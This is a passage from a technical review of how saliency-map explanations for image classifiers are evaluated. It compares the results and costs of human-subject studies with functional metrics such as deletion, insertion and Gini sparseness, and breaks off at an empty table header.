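Each scenario had eight groups of about 30 people. One group saw no maps, one saw the control map, and each of the others saw maps from one of the six methods. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new ones, and did this three times.

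Colin and colleagues call their score Utility. Let $\psi^{(K)}$ be a person who has studied $K$ photographs with maps, and let $\psi^{(0)}$ be a person who has studied the same photographs without them. Then

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output, whether or not it is correct. The overall Utility combines the scores from the three sessions, and a value above 1 means that the maps helped. Bold figures in the table are significantly better than seeing no map.

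| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM's score of 1.34 on huskies and wolves represents a large benefit. People who had seen its maps correctly predicted the classifier's output 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for people who had seen no maps. The control group scored slightly below the group without maps, so just having a map doesn't explain the gain.

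Utility scores from different scenarios are hard to compare because the best possible score depends on how well people do without maps. People without maps averaged 75% on the leaves, so even perfect predictions would give a Utility of only 1.33, which is lower than Grad-CAM's score on the huskies.

The plain gradient tied for last among the six methods on huskies and for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the evidence explains this. The husky classifier used large areas of background, which a gradient map breaks up into scattered dots. The leaf classifier seemed to use veins and edges, which are too fine for Grad-CAM's coarse grid. This explanation is reasonable, but the plain gradient beat Grad-CAM by only two percentage points on the leaves. With 21 test questions per person, luck alone would spread individual scores by about 8 points, so a comparison of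 two methods with 30 people per group could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points at best.

None of the methods helped on the ImageNet foxes. The differences between the eight groups were not statistically significant, so Grad-CAM's 0.90 doesn't show that its maps misled people. The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit either. With 240 people in eight groups, a one-way ANOVA has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about $f = 0.25$, conventionally a medium effect, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

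Colin and colleagues then looked for a property of the maps that would explain these results.

| Property | How they measured it | Relation to Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | deletion score | weak, possibly negative |
| Complexity | how far JPEG compression shrinks the map | simpler maps were more useful on huskies, unclear on leaves |
| Perceptual similarity | how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes look | strong: the more alike, the less useful |

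Some of the least useful methods on huskies and leaves had among the best deletion scores, which is a problem for researchers who develop methods by optimising deletion. Colin and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on faithfulness may make maps less useful. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because six methods per scenario are few for a correlation and deletion is a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

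Perceptual similarity is a plausible explanation for the failure on foxes. A saliency map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what it found there. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, a participant still doesn't know whether the classifier responded to their shape, size or colour. The strong correlation supports this explanation less than it appears to, because it combines scores from only three scenarios. The fox task also differs from the others in ways besides similarity, including the network used. A better test would vary the similarity of the classes while keeping everything else the same.

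### What the studies paid

The table gives participant pay for one cell, meaning one saliency method tested with one model on one dataset. The last column gives the cost of 180 cells, which cover 20 methods, three models and three datasets. The participant groups in Baer and colleagues' study saw maps of different accuracy instead of different methods, but the cost is calculated the same way.

| Study | Pay per person | Length of session | People per cell | Pay per cell | 180 cells |
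|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | $1.40 | 5–8 minutes | 30 | $50 | $9,000 |
| Baer and colleagues | £3 | 20 minutes (estimated) | 50 | £150 | £27,000 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | about $8.50 | 50 minutes | 32 | $272 | $49,000 |
| Kares and colleagues | £6 | 28 minutes | 58 | £350 | £63,000 |

The most expensive study cost more than the cheapest mainly because it used more of participants' time, as hourly pay was fairly similar. Kares and colleagues paid an average of £12.84 an hour, and Colin and colleagues' rate works out at between $10.50 and $16.80. But Kares and colleagues used about 27 hours of participants' time per method, while Colin and colleagues used no more than four.

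The $50 per cell figure comes from Colin and colleagues and is probably a little low. Paying thirty people $1.40 each costs $42, which leaves only $8 for everything else. If they paid all 1,150 people they recruited, the cost per cell was $67, and 180 cells would cost about $12,000. Each of the nine combinations of model and dataset also needs a group without maps and a group with a control map. At $50 per group, these add $900.

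A larger problem is that 30 people per cell are too few to rank 20 methods. There are 190 pairs to compare, so a few would differ significantly by chance alone. A simple correction requires about 2.6 times as many people, raising the cost from $9,000 to about $23,000. Kares and colleagues' design would also cost more, about £114,000 for its 180 cells, if it used the 106 people per method that the one-way calculation requires.

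These totals exclude platform fees, pilot studies and staff time. Nguyen and colleagues ran two pilots and had to raise pay from $10.20 to as much as $13.68 an hour to attract enough people. After a pilot, they dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because the maps were too noisy to be useful. This saved money but left the main study without a proper comparison for those three methods.

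### The cost of experts

Studies with specialists cost much more. If their time costs $100 an hour, a cell with 30 people in eight-minute sessions would cost $400, and the full set of 180 cells would cost $72,000. With session lengths and group sizes like those of Kares and colleagues, a cell would cost about $2,700 and the full set about $490,000.

Finding enough specialists would be harder than paying them. If each takes part only once, the smaller design needs 5,400 specialists and the larger one about 10,500. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of experts had five people using Grad-CAM and six using a different kind of explanation, far too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

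Stumpf and colleagues discuss having lay participants play the part of specialists. They think lay participants could play job applicants, since most people know what applying for a job is like, but that playing hiring managers would be more difficult. For a study of intensive care, they would recruit real nurses because participants need medical knowledge to interpret the explanations.

A cheaper plan is to test many methods with lay participants and only the best two or three with specialists. But the lay participants may reject a method that specialists would have found useful. For example, a radiologist might make good use of a detailed map that looks like noise to a layperson.

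### Whether studies are too expensive

Li and colleagues chose functional metrics partly because participants are costly. Cost is a fair reason not to test every combination in a large benchmark with people, and a stronger one if the participants must be doctors. It is a much weaker reason when researchers introduce one saliency method and claim that it helps people. Comparing the new method with three others in one scenario takes six groups, including one without maps and one with a control map, and would cost $300 at Colin and colleagues' rate.

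Staff time probably costs more than paying participants in a study of that size. Somebody has to write the instructions, build the website, get ethical approval and analyse the answers, and a month of a researcher's salary would easily exceed the £600 that Baer and colleagues paid their participants. Studies with people are also slow, which is another good reason to use functional metrics during development. An engineer who tries 50 versions of a method in a week can't recruit new people for each one.

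### Designs that others can reuse

If staff time is the main cost, reusing a design should save more than cutting participants' pay. Colin and colleagues released their data and software so that others could reuse their design. Since each participant saw only one condition, a researcher can test a new method on 30 new people and compare their results with the stored ones. The new study should still include its own group without maps, because people recruited years later may differ from the original participants.

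The Dagstuhl seminar produced outlines for three kinds of study: correcting a tumour classifier, checking a hiring system for fairness and helping nurses choose patients for intensive care. The outline for intensive care is the most complete:

1. A nurse reads about ten patients and chooses one for the only free bed.
2. The nurse sees the model's ranking, either alone or with one of two kinds of explanation, and may change the choice.
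3. The model is right in 80% of the cases, and the researchers report results separately for cases where it is right and where it is wrong.
4. They count how often nurses follow good advice, ignore good advice and follow bad advice.
5. A questionnaire at the end covers trust, satisfaction and perceived understanding.

These outlines would save planning time, but they are not yet finished designs. In the tumour outline, the group could not decide whether to tell participants the model's true accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%, and this choice could easily affect how much participants trust the model. The outlines also don't reduce the number of participants required. Their main benefit may be that different teams would measure the same things, which is badly needed. One speaker at the seminar had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications.

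### Stored human annotations

Another way to save money is to pay people once and store their answers. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) describes two ways to collect them. People can review existing maps, but their answers then apply only to those maps, and seeing a map may bias their judgment. Or they can mark the important parts of an image without seeing any map, which lets researchers compare the marks with maps from any method, including methods developed later.

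In one study, ten people were asked to outline the part of each image that mattered most for recognising the object. LIME's maps for 100 images had a precision of 0.39 against the combined outlines, so most of what LIME highlighted lay outside the areas people had marked.

The 2021 version covers 1,100 images and 400 texts, each marked by ten people. Mohseni and colleagues paid $0.40 for a batch of ten, so the collection cost about $600 before fees. Researchers can then use a program to score any number of saliency methods without paying anyone again.

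However, this low-cost benchmark measures plausibility, because its annotations record which parts of an image people consider relevant. Mohseni and colleagues say that it does not measure how well a map reflects the model. It also cannot replace a study of whether maps help people, because no participant uses a map to perform a task.

The benchmark is only a rough substitute even for asking people how good a map looks. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with participants' ratings of the Grad-CAM maps. Scores based on a plain outline of the object had a lower correlation, 0.27, probably because people care more about an animal's face than its flank.

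It also rules out some correct answers by design, because Mohseni and colleagues deleted every mark outside the object's outline to correct for unsteady hands. If an annotator had circled the snow behind the husky, they would have deleted that mark too.

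## Whether functional scores predict what people gain from a map

If maps with better functional scores were also more useful to people, researchers would need far fewer human studies. Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores had a weak and possibly negative relation to Utility. Three other studies tested the link between scores and usefulness in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues compared localisation scores with people's decisions about individual photographs, Kares and colleagues scored three saliency methods on seven metrics, and Baer and colleagues controlled how correct the maps were.

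### Heatmaps and similar photographs

In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, lay users accepted or rejected labels from a ResNet-34. One group saw only the network's confidence, and each of the others also saw one of these:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class its highest score
- a control map of the main object
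- three training photographs of the predicted class, chosen because the network's last convolutional layer responded to them much as it did to the test photograph

The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The rest were adversarial images, which Nguyen and colleagues had altered very slightly to make the network misclassify them. The table gives average accuracy over all three kinds as a percentage.

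| What people saw besides the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Control map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the control map. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another, although one of them did not depend on the classifier.

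Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a heatmap often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Similar photographs can reveal a wrong label. For example, when the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the photographs showed birds with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Every group had seen three random photographs of the predicted class before each question, so the gain from similar photographs probably came from their similarity or from having them next to the test photograph.

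Weighting the ordinary photographs to match the original ImageNet collection makes heatmaps look more helpful. Software that accepted or rejected labels by confidence alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who saw heatmaps did about 6 to 8 points better than the software. But this range includes the control map, which does not depend on the classifier, so Grad-CAM's advantage over that map was at most about two points.

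### Why explanations hurt on dog breeds

Dog breeds are harder because most people can't tell similar breeds apart. Here, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than people who saw only the network's confidence. All the groups did badly. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, because the network was wrong on two thirds of the images.

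The results for the ordinary dog photographs show what went wrong:

| What people saw besides the confidence | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Control map | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three similar photographs | 79.6% | 33.0% |

Extremal Perturbation heatmaps and photographs similar to the input made people more willing to accept a label, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted about four percentage points more of the right labels but rejected about nine points fewer of the wrong ones. A heatmap over a dog's body doesn't show which feature separates two breeds, and photographs of a nearly identical breed can make a wrong label look right.

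Whether this is harmful depends on how often the classifier is wrong. When the results were weighted to match the original dog photographs, most of which the classifier labelled correctly, people shown similar photographs were right 82.9% of the time. The classifier alone was right 81.1% of the time, and every other group did worse. Similar photographs therefore gave the best result on an ordinary mix of images and one of the worst when half the labels were wrong. A study that reports only one overall accuracy could support either conclusion, depending on how many of the labels it used were wrong.

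The 11 machine-learning experts also did better with similar photographs (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%). Nguyen and colleagues call the difference significant, but a Welch test on the published averages and standard deviations gives $t \approx 2.1$ with about five degrees of freedom, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

### What a correlation of 0.22 means

Nguyen and colleagues compared these results with functional scores on the 150 ordinary photographs in each dataset that the network had labelled correctly. They scored the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps against boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The metrics were IoU, the pointing game and weakly supervised localisation, which counts a hit when a box around the thresholded map has an IoU above 0.5 with the human-drawn box. They then correlated each score with people's accuracy on the same photograph.

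The highest correlation was 0.22, for the IoU of Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet. The pointing game gave 0.21 and weakly supervised localisation 0.15. The correlations for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets were between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. With 150 photographs, its 95% interval is about 0.06 to 0.37, so there is probably a relation on ImageNet, but not a strong one.

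Noise in the human answers would make the correlation look weaker than it is. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so accuracy on a photograph was usually 0, 50 or 100%. If half of that variation were luck, a true correlation of 0.31 would appear as 0.22. Even 0.31 would be too low to predict from a map's IoU whether it would help.

A bigger limitation is that the network labeled every photograph correctly, so "accept" was always the right answer. The correlations therefore show whether well-placed maps made people more willing to accept a correct label, but not whether they helped people catch a wrong one, which is usually why a person is asked to check. Nguyen and colleagues left out misclassified photographs because the boxes mark the true class, while the map explains the class the network predicted.

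These results are also limited to localisation. They are good evidence against using a box score to predict how well people will judge a classifier's labels, but they don't cover deletion, insertion or any other measure of faithfulness.

### Three methods, three verdicts

Kares and colleagues compared more kinds of metric in an analysis of 166 people. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants estimated a ResNet50's accuracy and predicted which of six further photographs of the class the model would classify correctly.

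Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best in both ratings and performance. But ratings of satisfaction, trust in the maps and trust in the classifier did not differ significantly between methods. Average satisfaction was between 3.87 and 3.98 on a five-point scale, and the confidence intervals rule out differences from Grad-CAM of more than about a third of a point.

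Users did perform best with Grad-CAM. With it, their estimates of the network's accuracy were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, against 20.3 with Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Both differences from Grad-CAM were significant. In the second task, the error rates were 37% with Grad-CAM, 39% with Guided Backpropagation and 40% with LIME, and only LIME was significantly worse than Grad-CAM. None of these results is especially good. If the six photographs were typical of ImageNet, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

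The functional metrics favoured a different method:

| Metric | Better | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop. | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | **.901** | .850 | .874 |
| Deletion | lower | .127 | **.069** | .128 |
| Monotonicity | higher | .734 | **.830** | .486 |
| Entropy complexity | lower | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Sparseness | disputed | .428 | .808 | .556 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | .910 | 1.673 | **.901** |
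| Energy-based pointing game | higher | .39 | **.44** | .41 |

Kares and colleagues treat lower Sparseness as better, so they rank Grad-CAM first on that metric. By their count, Guided Backpropagation scores best on four of the seven metrics, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one.

### The direction of the Sparseness score

Kares and colleagues computed Sparseness with Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations. They describe it as a count of the map's non-zero values, which would indeed be low for a concise map. But the Quantus documentation defines Sparseness as a Gini index and lists higher scores as better. DEEL-AI, which publishes another toolkit, gives the formula for a map with $n$ absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest:

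$$\text{Gini}(x) = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_{(i)}}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{(i)}} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

A higher Gini index means a more concentrated map. Four pixels with equal scores give an index of 0. If one pixel has all the score and the other three have none, the index is 0.75. Entropy decreases as a map becomes more concentrated, so it is highest for the four equal pixels.

The published numbers fit this reading. Guided Backpropagation's maps are the most concentrated by entropy, followed by LIME's and then Grad-CAM's. The Sparseness values give the same order only if higher values mean more concentrated maps. So Kares and colleagues almost certainly printed ordinary Gini values with the arrow pointing the wrong way.

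With the arrow corrected, Guided Backpropagation scores best on five of the seven metrics and Grad-CAM only on insertion. This sharpens the paper's main contrast, because Grad-CAM's users did best. The correction also removes an apparent contradiction, in which Grad-CAM was the most concise method on one complexity metric and the least concise on the other.

### Seven associations in the expected direction and five against it

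Kares and colleagues also tested whether people's estimates were better for classes whose maps had better scores. They fitted a separate model for each metric and each method. Each figure below is the change in people's error, in percentage points, for a one-unit rise in the metric. A negative figure means higher metric values went with better estimates. Only significant results have a label, and Sparseness is shown with its corrected direction.

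| Metric | Better | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop. | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | −6.85 | 0.54 | 9.54, contrary |
| Deletion | lower | 2.36 | 43.43, expected | 24.32, expected |
| Monotonicity | higher | −5.53 | 32.37, contrary | −0.86 |
| Entropy complexity | lower | −15.26, contrary | 9.03, expected | −1.38 |
| Sparseness | higher | 13.97 | −46.33, expected | −13.33, expected |
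| Average sensitivity | lower | −305.60, contrary | −1.63 | −95.04, contrary |
| Energy-based pointing game | higher | −13.80, expected | −17.78, expected | −5.38 |

The sizes can't be compared between rows because the metrics use different scales. For Guided Backpropagation, a 0.1 increase in the share of the map inside the box was associated with an error about 1.8 points smaller.

Five of the 12 significant associations run in the expected direction under the paper's reading of Sparseness, and seven do once that reading is corrected. Kares and colleagues called the Sparseness results counterintuitive and warned that developers might have to choose between concise maps and maps that people understand. After the correction, three of the four significant associations for the two complexity metrics favour concise maps, which leaves little support for the warning.

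The corrected table still gives little support for using these metrics in place of people, since seven out of 12 is about what random directions would produce. Higher entropy went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and worse ones for Guided Backpropagation. People also did better when Grad-CAM and LIME maps were less stable, which is hard to explain.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the labels suggest. Each group had more than 50 people, but they all saw the same 12 classes, so each metric took only 12 values per group. The statistical models accounted for differences between people but not between classes. If a class was easy to judge for an unrelated reason, every participant's answer would reinforce the same accidental association. With 12 independent points, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.58 to be significant.

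Deletion and the energy-based pointing game look most promising, because both have the expected sign for all three methods. But the study's instructions may have contributed to the pointing game result. Participants were told that a classifier was probably working well if the map highlighted distinctive features of the animal, and poorly if it highlighted unrelated areas. People who followed this advice would base their estimates on roughly what the pointing game measures. The advice would also mislead them about a classifier that reached high accuracy by relying on snow.

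Kares and colleagues suggest Guided Backpropagation for regulatory audits and other uses where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. This choice would be risky because the method's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's higher layers, and none of the seven metrics tests for that failure.

### Changing only the correctness

Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation differ in faithfulness, but also in colour, detail and how much of the picture they highlight, so we can't tell from either of these two studies which difference affected people. Baer and colleagues kept the maps' appearance the same and changed only the location of the highlighting.

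Each curve had 200 points, and a peak or valley 30 points long determined the simulated classifier's answer. The rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the right one. In the fully correct condition, the heatmap covered the whole peak or valley. At 70% correctness, it was nine points off to one side, so it covered 21 of the 30 points and nine points outside them. Each of the 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answer for 20 more without feedback.

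| Correctness | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of .500. Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a drop of .10, or two more errors in 20 answers, would be large enough to matter. For each comparison, they tested whether accuracy had dropped at all and whether they could rule out a drop that large.

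Accuracy was significantly lower with maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct maps, and lower at 70% than at 85%. It fell by only .019 between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a fall of .10. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Its 95% interval ran from a fall of .148 to a rise of .017, so the true effect could be no change at all, or it could be more than two extra errors. The results therefore don't show that a map that is 85% correct is good enough.

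### A threshold or a floor

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which making a map worse has little further effect. But a steady decline that reaches .500, the level of guessing, at about 60% correctness and stops there would fit the four averages nearly as well. At 70% correctness people were only .044 above guessing, so their accuracy could not fall another .10 unless the maps pushed them below chance.

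The individual scores are better evidence for the threshold. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 people scored at least .80, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody scored above .75. So a correct map seems to have let some people work out the task rather than helping everyone a little. A map nine points off prevented this almost completely.

Most participants gained little even from a perfect map. The format may have been part of the difficulty, since about one in nine participants across all groups described only the highlighting when asked what pattern the classifier used. People also had to work out what mattered in the highlighted area, as they did with the foxes in Colin and colleagues' study.

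### Right predictions, wrong rule

Of the 23 people who scored at least .80 with fully correct maps, 12 named the peaks and valleys as the pattern. Nine named something else, such as the trend or the amount of variation, and two named nothing. Some of these 11 may have learned to connect a shape with an answer without being able to describe it. Others may have understood the rule but explained it badly, because short written answers about abstract curves are hard to write and to code.

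Conversely, at 85% correctness, nine of the 17 people who named the rule scored below .80. Knowing the rule doesn't help much when the map points partly to the wrong stretch of the curve, though Baer and colleagues note that some brief answers may also have received too much credit.

Forward simulation, or predicting a model's output, is therefore a different skill from stating the rule the model follows. Forward simulation may be enough for an operator who needs to anticipate a system's next output, but an engineer who wants to know why a classifier will fail on new data needs to be able to state the rule. Nearly half of the best predictors in this group didn't show that they could.

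### When self-ratings track performance

People's confidence in their understanding fell much less than their accuracy did. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the classifier worked. When the maps were 70% correct, 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although people were barely doing better than guessing at both levels.

The five self-ratings correlated with accuracy at .28 to .43 in the fully correct group, but most correlations were close to zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings track performance only when explanations are fully correct, and mainly among people who predict well.

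For the two lowest levels, the near-zero correlations were almost inevitable. The proportion of heads in twenty coin tosses has a standard deviation of .112, and the scores at these levels had standard deviations of .131 and .125, so most of their variation was luck, which no rating could predict. The 85% group is a better test because its scores varied more. Most of its correlations were also near zero, but with 51 people, each is uncertain by almost .3 in either direction.

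Even if this pattern is partly due to chance, someone using a real saliency map doesn't know whether the map is correct, so they can't tell whether their feeling of understanding reflects actual understanding. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, go further and argue that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. If so, comparing users' satisfaction with and without a map would favour almost any map.

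### Why the correlations are weak

The studies conflict less than they appear to. The map's correctness affected people when Baer and colleagues varied it over a wide range, kept everything else constant and gave people a task they couldn't do without the map. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Kares and colleagues met any of these conditions. But Baer and colleagues didn't use a trained model or a saliency method, so their result doesn't show that a better deletion score would have had the same effect.

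Small differences between methods probably explain some of the weak results. In Kares and colleagues' study, the share of the map inside the box ranged only from .39 to .44 across methods. Baer and colleagues couldn't establish the effect of a 15-point difference in correctness with about 50 people per group, so a five-point difference would be very hard to detect. Small differences can't explain the low correlations for individual photographs in Nguyen and colleagues' study, where some maps missed the object almost entirely and people still answered correctly.

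On ImageNet, participants shown Grad-CAM maps accepted 89% of the correct labels, but they could also see the photograph, and most could probably have recognised the object without a map. Müller, Thoß and colleagues argue in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that classifying a fully visible picture is therefore a poor test of a map. They hid everything except the highlighted segments and asked both people and a ResNet to classify what was left.

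Under these conditions, the results for people and the network largely agreed. Both did well on Grad-CAM's segments for indoor scenes and landscapes and poorly on those for single objects. The pattern reversed for XRAI, a method that highlights connected regions. The network's accuracy on such segments is a functional score much like insertion, and here it predicted human performance reasonably well, probably because people and the network had the same task. But the results did not agree for segments based on where other people had looked or what they had marked, so even this score can't replace human testing in general.

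Most people couldn't identify the dog breeds, yet better localisation still had almost no relation to accuracy, so being able to solve the task by eye doesn't explain the result either. The more likely reason is that participants already knew where the dog was and needed to know which detail separated two breeds. A box score doesn't measure whether a map shows that detail. With Baer and colleagues' curves, by contrast, location was the information people lacked.

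Unreliable metrics must also weaken the correlations, because random error in a score makes it a worse predictor of anything. This affects insertion and deletion, whose rankings can change with the replacement value, much more than comparison with a fixed box, which gives the same score every time. Nguyen and colleagues' correlations were low because a box score measures the wrong thing for that task, however precise the box is.

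### Real models in an identical display

A newer experiment by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, partly fills the gap between the three studies. They used trained models and kept the display identical while changing how they calculated the scores. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what replaces a missing column of a data table. Some versions use a fixed value such as zero or the mean, and others draw values from the data. This choice is equivalent to choosing a replacement value for pixels in an image.

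The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw each case with the model's risk score and either a bar chart of the Shapley values or no explanation, then decided whether it was a risk. The functional metrics, which included deletion, insertion, sparsity and stability, did not predict which explanations people found clear or which increased their confidence. None of the explanations made decisions more accurate, but they consistently made analysts more confident.

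Every condition used the same bar chart, so differences in appearance can't explain why the metrics failed. The result may not carry over fully to saliency maps, because a bar chart of named columns is easier to read than a heatmap. The versions' explanations may also have been too similar for people to tell apart. Even so, the result is the strongest reason here to doubt that poor experimental control alone explains the weak link between scores and human benefit in image studies.

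Earlier and broader studies found similar results. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) used psychophysical experiments, which measure how people perceive and respond to stimuli, and found that metrics computed without people did not reflect what matters to them. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found only weak agreement between metrics and people's ratings of explanations that show how an input would have to change to get a different output. Adding more metrics to a model that predicts those ratings did not reliably improve its predictions and often made them worse.

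### What each measure can stand in for

Functional metrics can't replace studies with people when the claim is that a map helps somebody. They can replace them for other claims, and some measures taken from people are no better as substitutes:

| Measure | What a good score is evidence for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness metric | the map reflects the model, if the metric is reliable | whether people can use the map |
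| Localisation metric | the map falls on the marked region | whether people need help finding that region |
| Forward simulation | people can predict the model on similar inputs | whether they know its rule or make better decisions |
| Joint accuracy | decisions improve with that share of model errors | whether they improve when the model errs more or less often |
| Satisfaction and trust | people like the map or feel they understand it | whether they have learned anything true |

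A bad functional score can be more informative than a good one. If people depend on a map to find the evidence, and a test with a known answer shows that it points to the wrong place, a user study is unlikely to find that the map helps them. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, a modest displacement brought people close to guessing. But a perfect score doesn't guarantee that people will do well with the map, since more than half of the people with perfect maps failed to reach .80.

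Language models that can read images offer another possible substitute for participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 such models adapted versions of five human studies and compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the model's average differs from it. The model is certain to put explanations $i$ and $j$ in the same order as people if

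$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

A model can therefore be wrong about every score and still rank the explanations correctly, provided that its errors are similar.

The results were mostly positive but often uncertain. In one of the five studies, 70 healthcare professionals had used one of three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier. Twelve of the 14 models ranked the explanations in an order that correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five had confidence intervals entirely above zero. With three explanations, half of all possible orders correlate positively with the human ranking, so a positive correlation from a single model is weak evidence. Kenny and colleagues also gave the models feature scores as numbers in text, which doesn't test whether a model reads a heatmap as a person would.

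They present the approach as a complement to user testing, not a replacement. The inequality also limits how much money the approach can save. A model is most likely to rank explanations correctly when they differ greatly in how much they help people, but a study with a few dozen participants could detect a difference that large anyway. When two good saliency methods have similar effects, the model's errors could easily be larger than the difference between those effects.

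## Choosing and reporting several metrics together

Useless saliency maps such as Fake-CAM can score well on one metric but often score poorly on a different kind. Researchers therefore often recommend orthogonal metrics, which measure different properties. This is sound advice, but people can easily misread it as meaning that they should collect metrics that disagree.

### The argument for orthogonal metrics

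The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A map needs more than one property to be fit for most uses.
2. A map can have one of these properties and lack the others.
3. No available metric measures all of them.
4. An evaluation therefore needs at least one metric for each property that the use requires.

The properties a saliency map needs depend on its use. Someone who only wants to crop photographs around the main object needs good localisation and little else. A developer looking for faults needs maps that reflect the model and change with the class being explained.

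The second premise is the most secure because one example is enough to prove it. A constant map, for instance, is stable but not faithful. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette apply the same reasoning to people. They treat faithfulness and intelligibility (how well the user can understand an explanation) as independent, and argue that a useful explanation must reach a minimum level of both.

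They also propose that stability is a prerequisite for faithfulness, and plausibility a prerequisite for intelligibility, which would reduce the number of metrics needed. Both dependencies have exceptions, so it is safer to measure all four properties separately. A faithful map of a fragile network is unstable, and the snow map of the husky was implausible but easy to understand.

Some metrics cover two properties, which slightly weakens the third premise. Pinto and Paquette count forward simulation as a test of both faithfulness and intelligibility, because people can predict a model's output only if the explanation is accurate and they understand it. But when people fail, the score doesn't show whether the explanation was inaccurate or they didn't understand it.

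The conclusion supports choosing metrics because they cover the required properties, not because their correlations are low. A metric that gave each map a random number would have almost no correlation with any other metric, but adding it would make an evaluation worse.

### What a correlation can mean

How to read the correlation between two metrics depends on whether they are supposed to measure the same property:

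| | High correlation | Low correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same property | one metric may be enough, unless both have the same flaw | at least one is faulty, or the name covers two properties |
| Different properties | the methods may differ mainly in one feature that affects both scores | report both, if each is reliable |

Noise lowers every correlation, so an evaluator should rule it out first. If two metrics have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

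$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, the rankings of the two removal orders had alphas of 0.48 and 0.24 with the mean colour. Two metrics this unreliable would have a correlation of only about 0.34 on a single image, even if they measured exactly the same thing. Averaging over $N$ images raises a reliability of $\alpha$ to

$$\frac{N\alpha}{1 + (N-1)\alpha}$$

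A reliability of 0.24 for a single image rises to 0.97 when scores are averaged over 100 images. Noise from individual images could therefore easily explain why two metrics disagree about one photograph, but it is unlikely to explain a disagreement between averages over hundreds.

### Seven methods and five scores

Li and colleagues scored the same seven methods on several properties in 2020, which makes their experiments a convenient test. The table gives the methods' average scores over two datasets and two networks, with the best in each column in bold.

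| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | IoSR (higher) | Insertion (higher) | Class sensitivity (lower) | Maximum sensitivity (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
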